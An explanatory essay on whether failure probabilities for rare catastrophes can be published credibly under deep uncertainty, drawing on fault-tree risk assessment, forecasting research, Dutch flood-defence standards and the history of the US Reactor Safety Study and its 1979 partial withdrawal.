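# Whether probabilities of catastrophic failure can be published credibly under deep uncertainty

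## What a failure probability says, and what deep uncertainty does to it

A failure probability is the chance that a stated system fails in a stated way within a stated time or number of uses. Nuclear regulators, energy utilities and space agencies work with such figures. More recently, people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence have used them too, and some state a "p(doom)", their own probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. For things that fail often, a failure probability is little more than a count. If 100 of 10,000 pumps don't run when started, the estimate is 1 in 100. An industry that has had one meltdown, or none, has almost nothing to count, but the figure it publishes can look as exact as the one for pumps.

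The American nuclear programme ran into this difficulty early. In a 1957 study for Congress, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated reactors, wanted to add how unlikely such an accident was. Based on a poll of experts, it put the chance at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), but conceded that no one "knows now or will ever know" the exact value (Wellock 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

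It is odd to publish those two statements together. Whether anyone can defend a failure probability under deep uncertainty, and whether they should publish it if they can, depends a good deal on what the number means.

### Frequency, belief and ignorance

"One in a million per reactor-year" can be a long-run frequency, meaning that a great many similar reactors, run for a very long time, would have about one accident per million reactor-years. It can also be a degree of belief, meaning how strongly someone expects an accident given what they know, and in practice the odds at which they should be willing to bet.

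The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives two everyday examples, a 30% chance of rain tomorrow and a probability of roughly 0.0004 that a radium atom decays within a year. The radium figure is easy to read as a frequency, since a speck of radium holds an enormous number of atoms and physicists can count the decays. Tomorrow happens only once, so one can check the forecaster only by collecting all the days on which she said 30% and seeing whether it rained on about three in ten of them. Calibration is this match between stated probabilities and how often things happen.

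Degrees of belief have to obey the laws of probability. According to the "Dutch book" argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* discusses under subjective probability, a person whose beliefs break these laws will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. So nobody should be 60% sure that a pump will start and also 60% sure that it won't. But beliefs can obey these laws and still be wrong, so the argument can't show whether 60% was a good estimate.

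Published figures for rare disasters usually combine counts of events such as pump failures and power cuts with analysts' judgement about what they can't count. Units such as "per year" or "per launch" then make the whole figure look as if it came from counting.

A second distinction is between chance and ignorance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains it with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Which face comes up is a matter of chance, while not knowing what is on the other three faces is ignorance. Going by the faces you have seen, you might say that the probability of a star is 1/3, but the real frequency could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6. You could narrow that range by turning the die over, but not by thinking about how dice roll.

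Risk analysts call the chance part "aleatory" and the ignorance part "epistemic". Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not, so the classification depends on the modeller. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, add that in engineering the two often occur together and interact. Analysts at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) say the ambiguity between the two is well recognised even in conventional risk assessment. They report one view that this ambiguity is unimportant as long as it doesn't affect what a decision-maker would learn from the study.

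The same failure probability can describe different risks to a fleet of plants. If 100 plants of the same design each have a stated failure probability of 1% a year, and the 1% is pure chance, the fleet will average about one failure a year. But an analyst could also arrive at 1% by being 90% sure that the design is sound and will never fail, and 10% sure that it has a hidden flaw that gives each plant a 10% chance of failing each year. The fleet would then have either no failures or about ten a year, and a single failure would show that the design is flawed. An insurer or a regulator would want to know which situation the 1% describes, but they can't tell from the figure alone.

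### How to calculate a disaster nobody has seen

When engineers can't count disasters directly, they count smaller failures and use those counts to estimate how likely a disaster is. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, gives the three questions behind it: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences?

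In 1953 the statistics director at General Electric's Hanford reactors proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the probability of each one and combining the results. Eight months later the company found that it couldn't get realistic answers. According to Bartel, its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and the statisticians didn't understand the reactors while the engineers didn't understand the statistics. In 1962 Bell Labs devised a workable notation, the fault tree, for the American ballistic missile programme.

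PRA uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree runs forwards from something going wrong, the initiating event, and branches at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works. A fault tree runs backwards from the failure of one safeguard to the combinations of broken parts that would cause it, joined by "and" (all of these must fail) or "or" (any one is enough). If the failures are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an "and" and, provided the probabilities are small, roughly adds them at an "or". The fault trees supply the branch probabilities for the event tree.

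Here is a small example. A plant loses outside power 0.01 times a year, or once a century. It has two backup generators, and each fails once in 100 demands. The event tree has one initiating event (outside power goes) and one safeguard (backup power). The fault tree for the backup has a single "and": generator A fails and generator B fails. If the two fail independently, total loss of power has a yearly frequency of

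0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million.

Nobody has watched this plant for a million years. The answer comes from three quantities that people can actually observe, plus the word "independently".

Suppose that the word is wrong. Both generators may draw on the same bad batch of fuel, or the same technician may have left the same valve shut on each. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Say that a tenth of generator failures have a shared cause that stops both machines. Each generator still fails once in 100 demands, but that 0.01 now splits into 0.001 for the shared cause and 0.009 for the generator's own faults. The chance of losing both is 0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.001081, and the yearly frequency of total power loss is

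0.01 × 0.001081 = 0.0000108, or about 1 in 100,000.

So the risk is ten times higher, though no machine has become any less reliable. More than nine-tenths of the new figure comes from the shared cause. Buying a third generator hardly helps, assuming that the shared cause stops that one as well:

| Share of generator failures with a common cause | Total power loss, two generators | Total power loss, three generators |
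|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 1 in 100,000,000 a year |
| 1% | about 1 in 500,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 93,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 20% | about 1 in 48,000 | about 1 in 50,000 |

The share in the left-hand column affects the result more than any other input, and it is also the hardest to observe because double failures are rare.

Reactor engineers had this argument around 1969, over the possibility that the emergency shutdown system would fail after a routine disturbance. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Multiplication easily produces such figures. Five independent safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 demands will all fail together once in a quadrillion. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, allowed for common causes, such as an electrical fire or a shared manufacturing defect, and estimated that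 the shutdown system would fail about once in 1,000 demands. A shared manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Wellock reports that the AEC adviser Stephen Hanauer told his superiors the General Electric number was "nonsense".

An analyst can add a common cause to the tree, but a branch that nobody thought to draw is a worse problem. Suppose that once in 10,000 years a flood cuts the power line and disables both generators. That path alone is ten times as likely as everything in the corrected calculation, and varying the generator failure rates will never reveal it.

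### Deep uncertainty

In the late 1960s Hanauer explained why the AEC was not ready to rely on probabilities. He could not be sure that the analysts had considered all the ways to fail, that their model of a severe accident matched the accidents that would happen, or that the failure data were good enough. Poor data create ordinary uncertainty, which a range can often express, but his other two doubts are about the model itself.

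Deep uncertainty is the state in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the model of how an outcome arises or the probabilities of its inputs. Lohn's die was known to have six faces, but under deep uncertainty you don't know how many faces there are, and people disagree about whether it is a die. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, who work on methods for making decisions in this state, argue that analysts cannot treat some uncertainties probabilistically, including uncertainty about the structure of the model and expert disagreement over probabilities. They consider these the more important kinds.

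The AEC ran into this problem in the mid-1960s, when it commissioned probabilities to accompany an update of the 1957 study. One contractor, using the little operating data available, concluded that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. A second estimate, which combined judgement with failure data and system diagrams, ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year. At their closest, the two results differ by a factor of 200,000. The regulatory staff decided that the estimates were useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

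The idea goes back at least to two economists writing in 1921. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, sorted probabilities into three types. Some can be worked out in advance, like the chance of a six on a fair die. Others come from statistics on similar cases, like the chance that a building burns down. The third type, which he called "estimates", applies where no valid group of similar cases exists. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory, a situation too unlike any other for statistics to be compiled. Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for the rest.

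Knight insisted that people do judge probabilities in unique cases and have to, although he is often cited as if he had shown that numbers are meaningless there. He thought statistics and estimates differed only in degree. He also noticed that people both make an estimate and judge how far to trust it, and suggested that one way to base the second judgement on evidence is to look at how the same person's judgements have turned out in all sorts of other situations. Forecasting tournaments now score their entrants in more or less this way.

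John Maynard Keynes went further, holding that many probabilities have no numerical value and that some pairs can't even be ranked. For example, a walker who sees a high barometer and black clouds may have no rational basis for calling rain more likely than not, less likely, or evenly balanced. The Cambridge mathematician Ramsey (1922) thought that Keynes exaggerated the difficulty. Keynes supposed that some probability relation holds between any two propositions, even "My carpet is blue" and "Napoleon was a great general", so his theory naturally includes many probabilities that can't be given numbers. Reactor accidents are different because pump records and power cuts plainly bear on them, but it is unclear how much of the total risk this evidence covers.

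Risk analysts still have not settled the matter. According to Experts in Uncertainty's *Deep Uncertainty*, many are content with subjective probability, backed by careful checks of how the answer changes with the assumptions, while others, often borrowing Knight's language, maintain that nobody can define the probabilities in some contexts. Neither view implies that an unknown risk is small. Smith and Stern (2011), writing about climate policy, call it "completely untenable" to act as if large uncertainties meant small risks. They also point out that a model can improve understanding long before it produces realistic numbers.

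### Four senses of "credible"

Nuclear engineers used the word "credible" before they had any probabilities to apply it to. Early reactor designers planned for the "maximum credible accident", and they used engineering judgement to decide which events were credible. As Bartel explains, they counted loss of outside power as a credible start to an accident but not a meteor strike, although everyone agreed that a meteor strike was possible.

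A published number can be "credible" in four senses. It may be accurate, meaning that it is close to the real frequency or, if it expresses a degree of belief, that it comes from a well-calibrated source. It may be traceable, meaning that a reader can follow its derivation from the data and assumptions. Outsiders may have reviewed it, or the public may simply believe it.

A number can have one of these qualities without the others. The one-in-a-million figure for the two generators is completely traceable, since it has three factors and one assumption, but it is wrong by a factor of ten if a tenth of failures share a cause. The AEC's 1957 figure might have been right, but nobody could retrace how the experts polled had reached their estimates. Regulators still believed in one in a million for years, until the 1974 draft of the Reactor Safety Study, the first full PRA of nuclear plants, gave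 a much higher figure. Reviewers rejected General Electric's one in 400 trillion, so review can catch an absurd number. It is less good at catching a plausible one, because reviewers who have also never thought of the flood will approve a tree that leaves it out. Wellock writes that quantitative comparisons of risks and benefits did not persuade the public, and that support for nuclear power eroded through the 1970s.

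Everyone wants a failure probability to be accurate, but for rare disasters nobody can check that in time. AEC staff, for example, informally set a target of 1 in 10 million for any single accident scenario, which would take generations of operating experience to confirm. Derivations and reviews can be inspected now, so in practice people judge the estimate by them instead. Much of the disagreement over publication is about how well they indicate accuracy.

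### Four positions on publishing

Some would publish the number with its uncertainty, arguing that people have to decide anyway and an open estimate is better than a hidden one. Others would calculate the numbers to find weak points and compare designs, but would not publish them combined into a single overall probability. A third group holds that no defensible number exists under deep uncertainty, so nobody should publish one. A fourth group, which includes Lohn, would publish something other than a single probability, such as bounds or a set of scenarios.

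## The case for publishing a number with its uncertainty

Advocates of publishing the number start from the fact that somebody has to decide how much to spend on safety. Suppose a $10 million measure would remove the chance of a $5 billion loss. The measure pays for itself if that chance is at least $10 million divided by $5 billion, or 0.2%. A company that declines it is acting as if the chance were below 0.2%, even if nobody there has written a probability down. Unless the company publishes a figure, a neighbour who thinks the chance is nearer 1% will find it hard to challenge that assumption.

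The calculation leaves out a few things. If the measure only halves the chance of the loss, the break-even point rises to 0.4%. If the company would pay just $500 million of the loss and others would bear the rest, declining is in its own financial interest at any chance below 2%. The company may also have a better use for the $10 million. If another measure would prevent $5 of expected loss for every dollar spent, turning down the first one implies only that the company puts the chance below 1%. Outsiders therefore can't infer a company's beliefs from its budget alone, which is a reason to ask the company to state them.

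The argument also proves less than it seems to, because the company only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 0.2% to decide on this measure. A chance of 0.01% would lead to the same decision as a chance of 0.0001%.

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) apply the same kind of reasoning to whole technologies. They say that no risk is acceptable in isolation, and that people accept a risk because it comes with the option that has the best mix of cost, benefit and risk. They use this to answer critics who distrusted the Reactor Safety Study because no list of accidents can be complete. An analysis of whatever replaces the reactors will have gaps too, so in their view the gaps can't count against reactors alone. That is fair, but the accidents missing from one list may be much worse than those missing from the other.

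### A distribution over the frequency

For Kaplan and Garrick, risk is the full set of answers to the three questions of probabilistic risk assessment, set out in a table where each line gives a scenario, its likelihood and its damage. They dislike the common shortcut of multiplying probability by damage, because it treats a rare catastrophe and a frequent small accident as the same. They prefer to sort the scenarios by damage and add up the likelihoods, starting with the worst. The resulting curve shows the chance of at least 10 deaths, at least 1,000 deaths, and so on.

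When analysts present such a curve, somebody always asks how confident they are in it. Kaplan and Garrick answer by keeping the word "frequency" for the long-run count and "probability" for how confident someone is about what that count would be. The analyst then publishes a probability distribution over the frequency. In the simplest case, with one type of accident and three possible frequencies, it might look like this:

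| Possible frequency of the accident | Analyst's confidence in it | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 a year | 50% | 0.000005 |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 40% | 0.00004 |
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 10% | 0.0001 |

The analyst thinks the most likely frequency is 1 in 100,000, and is 90% sure that it is no higher than 1 in 10,000. But the average, which gives the fair odds for a bet on a failure next year, is 0.000145, or about 1 in 6,900. More than two-thirds of that average comes from a possibility the analyst considers only 10% likely. All three figures accurately summarize the same beliefs, so an operator allowed to publish just one could choose the one that makes the risk look smallest. Publishing the whole table lets readers see what a single figure would leave out.

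Kaplan and Garrick answer the complaint that there isn't enough data for probabilities by arguing that this is exactly when people need them, since they see statistics as the way to handle data and probability as the way to handle the lack of it. They define probabilities by comparison with a lottery. A probability of 0.632, for a horse race or a reactor, means you are as confident of the outcome as you would be of drawing number 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. This comparison explains what a stated probability means, but it can't show that the person stating it has good grounds for it.

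### Scoring the numbers

If people state probabilities for enough events, others can check whether they have good grounds for them. Vague words make this much harder, and they can also mislead. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the Bay of Pigs invasion's chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean the odds were good.

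Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested whether precise forecasts of world events contain more information than vague ones in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017). Foreign-policy analysts often say that such events are too complicated for the difference between 60% and 70% to mean anything. If they are right, rounding the forecasts should not make them less accurate.

Researchers took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers had made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The forecasts answered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers gave each forecast a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens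 and 0.36 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The researchers then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a broader category and scored it again. With three categories, for example, any forecast above 67% became 83.3%.

The categories are meant to match the language of intelligence reports. "We judge that" on its own divides the probability scale into two categories, "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence divide it into three, and official word lists running from "remote" to "almost certain" divide it into seven. The table gives the median worsening of the Brier score on a question. "Superforecasters" are people who finished in the top 2% in one year of the tournament.

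| Rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 categories | 22.1% worse | 141.7% worse |
| 3 categories | 7.3% worse | 54.7% worse |
| 7 equal categories | 1.2% worse | 10.2% worse |
| 7 categories, official 2015 list | 0.9% worse | 1.7% worse |

The forecasters could make finer distinctions than the usual phrases allow, and rounding hurt the best of them most. Their percentage losses are so large partly because their original scores were so good, with a median of 0.032 against 0.121 for all forecasters (lower is better). For forecasters as a whole, nearly all the loss comes from rounding to only two or three categories. Using exact percentages instead of seven categories improves their scores by about 1%.

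Friedman and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. Everyone in it gave numbers and nobody was randomly assigned to forecast in words, so it only compares numbers with rounded numbers. The participants were volunteers. They made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the results can't show how well people judge events years away.

The size of the probabilities matters even more for disasters. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains in accuracy were especially large for very rare events. In the paper, this is true of the superforecasters, whose scores on forecasts below about 14% got 32% worse at the median when those forecasts were rounded to seven equal categories. For forecasters as a whole, the same rounding slightly improved the median score, which suggests that many of their near-zero forecasts were too confident. "Rare" in this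 tournament meant a few per cent. For much smaller probabilities, Brier scores barely differ. If an accident doesn't happen, the scores for forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million differ by one millionth. The study is good evidence that people can usefully distinguish 5% from 15%, but it has no bearing on whether anyone can distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million, the probabilities a reactor regulator would care about.

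### How the Dutch published the chance of a flood

A Dutch programme has calculated and published probabilities of catastrophic failure for the flood defences of a whole country. About 60% of the Netherlands can flood. After the flood of 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people, a government commission proposed the water levels that each dike should withstand. In the west, the proposed level had a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any year. The chance of a given water level was a substitute for the chance of a flood. Rijkswaterstaat's *De veiligheid van Nederland in kaart* explains that engineers knew too little about the strength of the dikes to calculate the chance of a flood.

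Between 2001 and 2005, analysts tried the full calculation on 16 "dike rings", areas protected by a connected chain of flood defences. A second project, VNK2, extended it to the rest of the country. *The VNK2 Project* (Jongejan, Stefess and colleagues, 2011) describes the method. Analysts divided each ring into sections, usually 200 to 1,000 metres long, within which the dike and the ground vary little, and considered the main ways a section can fail. For example, water can run over the top, the slope can slide, or water can work channels through the ground underneath until the dike collapses, which is called "piping". For each type of failure, they compared the probability distribution of the heaviest load in a year with that of the section's strength. The failure probability is the chance that the load exceeds the strength.

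A ring floods if any one of its sections fails. For two sections the probability is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

and the analysts worked through the ring adding sections in this way. The last term depends on how far the sections tend to fail together. Take a ring of 100 sections, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a year. If they fail independently, the ring has a chance of about 1 in 100. If the same storm would break all of them, it is only 1 in 10,000. A shared cause made the plant with two generators more dangerous because both had to fail, but it makes a dike ring safer because a single breach is enough to flood it. Dikes are somewhere in between, since a storm loads many sections at once while the soil varies from place to place.

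The calculation changed what the Dutch thought was wrong with their dikes. Rijkswaterstaat, the national public works agency, reports that the dikes tend to be too narrow rather than too low, and can give way before any water flows over the top. *Flood Risks and Safety in the Netherlands (Floris)*, a report on the first 16 rings, had already identified piping as the greatest threat in most of them. The analysts also found a strong "length effect", meaning that a longer defence is more likely to have bad ground under some stretch of it. Checking whether each cross-section can hold back a given water level will miss this effect.

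The results also helped to decide where to spend money, and Helpdesk Water's *Flood risk in the Netherlands* lists ranking dike reinforcements among their uses. In one ring near Rotterdam, Jongejan and colleagues found that the repair that most lowered the probability of a flood barely changed the expected damage, because a breach elsewhere would do more harm. They also found that uncertainty about the soil usually mattered more than uncertainty about the models, so improving the estimates meant collecting more soil data.

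Part of the case for publication is moral. People who live behind a dike could drown if it fails, but they did not choose its strength and can't inspect the sand beneath it, so they have a claim to know what the people in charge of the dike believe about it. In the Netherlands, the report on each dike ring went online while the research was still under way, according to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Milieu's *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Milieu* (2015), a letter to parliament. The minister also pointed to a website where residents can enter their postcode and see how deep the water could get in their street and where the nearest dry places are. That is probably more useful than a failure probability to someone wondering what to do in a flood.

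Politicians used the probabilities too. During the 2013–14 session, a member of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, asked how the project's figures differed from the legal standards, what the government would do about the risk they revealed, and how it was dealing with piping. The member probably could not have asked these questions if the estimates had not been published.

Since 2017 Dutch law has used flood probabilities. PBL's *Kleine kansen* (2014), published while the policy was still being prepared, sets out the starting point that nobody's yearly chance of dying in a flood should exceed 1 in 100,000. Engineers can work back from this to the maximum flood probability for an area. If half the residents would get out in time and a flood would kill 1% of those who stayed, a person's yearly chance of dying is the flood probability × 0.5 × 0.01. To keep that below 1 in 100,000, the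 flood probability must be below 1 in 500 a year. If only a tenth would get out and 5% of the rest would die, the limit is 1 in 4,500. Where a flood would kill very many people or do enormous damage, the government sets a stricter limit. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2017) reports the resulting standards, which are set separately for 234 stretches of dike and allow maximum flood probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million a year.

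Dutch engineers depart from Kaplan and Garrick's recommendation by folding all uncertainty, from the weather to their own ignorance of the subsoil, into a single probability for each stretch of dike, much like the average of 1 in 6,900 in the table above. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection explains that an inspector has to decide whether a dike meets the standard, and a distribution over frequencies would show only how likely it is to do so. The network accepts that, as a result, the probability can change when the dike has not. For example, engineers think a new dam is much less likely to burst once it has held a full reservoir.

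But a single number also leaves out where the risk comes from. As with the fleet of plants that each had a 1% failure probability, a dike's annual failure probability of 1 in 1,000 may come entirely from chance variation in the weather, or it may come from a 1% chance that there is a sand layer that would make the dike fail about every ten years. Drilling would help only in the second case. A resident who sees only "1 in 1,000" can't tell which case applies, but the VNK2 analysts could, because their method shows how much each uncertain quantity contributes to the result.

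### The charge of false precision

The oldest objection to publishing a probability as a number is that it overstates how much is known. The US National Intelligence Council said in 2007 that it used words because precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". Barbara Mellers, a psychologist who worked on the rounding study, agrees that false precision can be a problem, but she thinks using a few broad categories instead made geopolitical forecasts worse.

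Supporters of publication argue that if a single number suggests too much knowledge, analysts should also publish a distribution wide enough to reflect what they don't know. Psychologists can test by experiment whether readers pay attention to the range. The harder problem is that the range comes from the same model as the number, so a flaw in the model can distort both.

If each of the three inputs in the two-generator example could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the generators fail independently, the plant loses all power somewhere between once in 8 million years and once in 125,000 years. This range accounts for errors in the inputs but not in the diagram, so an honest analyst could publish it, believe it was cautious, and still miss the true rate. If a tenth of generator failures have a shared cause, the central estimate becomes about once in 93,000 years, which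 is already outside the range. A flood that knocks out everything once in 10,000 years would put the rate far outside it.

To address this difficulty, Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a line to the table for "other" accidents, meaning those nobody has thought of. They argue that the absence of any such accident so far is evidence, and that an analyst can use Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence) to work out how much it should change the probability of one.

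An accident-free record is often weak evidence about how frequently unlisted kinds of accident occur. Suppose an industry has run for 1,000 reactor-years without one. One analyst began undecided between a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and one of 1 in a million. The clean record was about 90% likely under the first and 99.9% likely under the second, so her average estimate hardly moves, from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 21,000. A colleague who began 99% sure of the lower frequency now has an average of roughly 1 in 500,000. Both applied Bayes' theorem correctly to the same evidence, but their estimates differ by a factor of 25 because they started with different beliefs. If unlisted accidents make up most of the total risk, the published distribution will mainly reflect the analyst's starting belief.

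The Dutch are in a better position than most because they have had centuries of floods to learn from, and their local water authorities look for signs of piping during every high water. Even so, their model has gaps. Jongejan and colleagues say the calculations could not include some uncertainties, such as the state of the foundations under centuries-old structures. For these, the analysts assumed whatever seemed most likely and checked how much the result would change if they were wrong. Kolen and Nicolai (2025), in *BREACH-METHOD*, criticise the risk method used to set the Dutch standards for treating all dike sections as independent and neglecting how the system behaves as a whole. They can do this because the method is public, but a range around the old figures would not have warned a resident about this problem.

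## The case for using the numbers but not a headline total: nuclear reactors

American reactor regulators faced a flawed risk model in the 1970s and responded by trusting some of its results more than others. In their view, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is good at finding a plant's weak points and ranking them by importance, but nobody should rely on the overall accident probability it produces.

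Errors that change the total risk can leave the ranking of its causes intact. Suppose analysts find two ways for a reactor core to melt, a broken pipe at 1 in 50,000 a year and a power failure at 1 in 200,000. The total is 1 in 40,000. If the pump data behind both figures are ten times too optimistic, the real total is 1 in 4,000, but the pipe is still four times as dangerous as the power failure and still the thing to fix first. If the analysts also missed a third path, at 1 in 1,000, the real total rises to 1 in 800, but the order of the two paths they found stays the same.

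### An estimate the AEC kept to itself

American regulators came to this view after trying hard to produce a total. In 1964 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked the AEC to update its 1957 accident study, which opponents of nuclear power liked to quote. Wellock calls the request a major mistake. Reactors had grown since 1957, which raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC's two estimates of the probability of an accident differed wildly, and under the more pessimistic one a fleet of 1,000 reactors could have had two major accidents a year.

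The AEC published none of this. Engineers elsewhere were already using fault trees, but only to compare versions of a design, because they knew that their data were limited and that they might have missed some mishaps.

The AEC could not withhold the update for long, because people knew it existed. It refused requests from the antinuclear movement and then one from Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, to whom it promised an entirely new study. By 1973 a lawyer for antinuclear groups was threatening to sue, and the AEC decided that it had to release the update, which would give newspapers a number of deaths without any probability that the AEC trusted.

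### The Reactor Safety Study

The new study had begun in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who had dismissed General Electric's shutdown figure as nonsense, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Rasmussen warned of a significant lack of precision in the result. Commissioner James Ramey worried more about publicity, and joked that he was against the study if it showed even one death. He had the staff add a section comparing nuclear risks with everyday ones, and that section became the executive summary.

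The study took about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. By the time they finished, Congress had abolished the AEC and given its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published the study in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known by its report number, WASH-1400.

Rasmussen's team studied one plant of each of the two main American types and drew event trees for thousands of possible accident paths. They based their fault trees on failure rates for pumps, pipes and valves and on how often operators and maintenance crews make mistakes. For accidents that released radioactivity, they combined the size of the release with the weather and the number of people nearby, giving 140,000 combinations. They then applied the results to the 100 reactors they expected to be running by about 1980.

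They put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or one every 200 years for the whole fleet. That was fifty times the one in a million that regulators had been used to. According to Wellock, designers had concentrated on huge pipe breaks and burst reactor vessels, but most of the calculated risk came from small leaks, human error and failures of several components from a shared cause.

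The executive summary was reassuring all the same, because the team expected that most core melts would kill nobody outside the plant. The summary gives these chances of "early" deaths, meaning those within about a year of the accident:

| Early deaths | One reactor, per year | 100 reactors, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
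| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

The summary gave the same yearly chance, one in a million, for a meteor killing 1,000 people in an American town. It put an individual's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident.

These comparisons set calculated risks beside risks counted from actual events. They also left out cancer deaths because, according to a footnote, matching data were lacking for other kinds of accident. According to another part of the summary, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year would cause 170 extra cancers a year for a few decades, or about 5,000 over thirty years. The chance of ten or more early deaths was only a third as large, so an accident could cause thousands of cancers and still look minor on the graph that included meteors.

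The Reactor Safety Study gave an uncertainty of a factor of five either way for its probabilities. It admitted that its list of accidents couldn't be proved complete, but considered it unlikely that the list had missed one that would change the overall risk much.

The AEC's own regulatory staff had reviewed the draft in November 1974 (Atomic Energy Commission, 1974). They called the study a breakthrough and agreed that the risk was very low. They thought the core-melt figure was substantially too high, partly because the study team had often treated a partial failure, such as a cracked pipe, as a complete one. But they complained that the team had asserted the uncertainty in its final results without showing any calculation for it.

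The reviewers were unhappy about earthquakes too. In the draft, the chance of an earthquake stronger than a plant's design allowed for was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year, and the chance that enough systems would then fail to melt the core was between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. The team concluded that earthquakes did not matter much and left them out of the detailed analysis. Multiplying the higher ends of the two ranges gives

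1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 100,000 a year,

which is about a sixth of the draft's whole core-melt estimate of 1 in 17,000. The reviewers called the treatment too shallow to support the conclusion.

### The Lewis review

Promoters of nuclear power used the meteor comparison to help pass a law limiting what companies would have to pay after an accident. This troubled Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw nuclear policy. He asked for a review, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis.

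The group reported in September 1978. Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, sent Congress a policy statement that sets out the group's findings. The reviewers praised the study as the most complete picture of accident probabilities available, and thought event trees and fault trees were the best way to estimate those probabilities when the data were adequate. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated", because data were often lacking, the team couldn't quantify common-cause failures, and some of its statistical methods were questionable.

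They also said that the team had ignored or evaded some sound comments from critics, and that the report was so unclear that outside experts struggled to follow its reasoning. They faulted the executive summary for describing the study poorly and leaving readers too confident in its results. Lewis later said the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe, and should never have been attached to the report.

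The industry accepted much of this but not the conclusion that the total could be either too high or too low. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, written by the consultancy Science Applications for the Electric Power Research Institute, put the study's average result most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. If those factors apply to the core-melt figure, the best estimate would be about 1 in 240,000 per reactor-year and the worst about 1 in 5,000. The same analysts thought the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13. So both sides agreed that the study had badly understated its uncertainty, but the industry offered another estimate of a quantity that Lewis's group thought nobody could yet determine.

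### What the NRC withdrew in 1979

People often remember the policy statement of 18 January 1979 as a rejection of the Reactor Safety Study. The statement and the staff instructions issued with it were more selective:

| Part of the study | NRC position from January 1979 |
|---|---|
| Executive summary | Withdrew any past endorsement |
| Overall risk of a reactor accident | No longer considered the figure reliable |
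| Comparisons with other risks | Allowed only with the wide uncertainty shown |
| Probabilities of particular events | Not to be the main basis for any regulatory decision |
| Failure probability of a subsystem | Allowed with adequate data, if staff could quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious analysis |
| Ranking accident paths | Allowed where the cases were similar enough to compare |
| Comparing designs or requirements | Allowed, if staff took the criticisms into account |
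| PRA as a method | Supported wider use |

The NRC withdrew its assurance that the total was meaningful, but it did not hide the total. It kept distributing the study with the Lewis report attached, and anyone could still add up the accident paths themselves.

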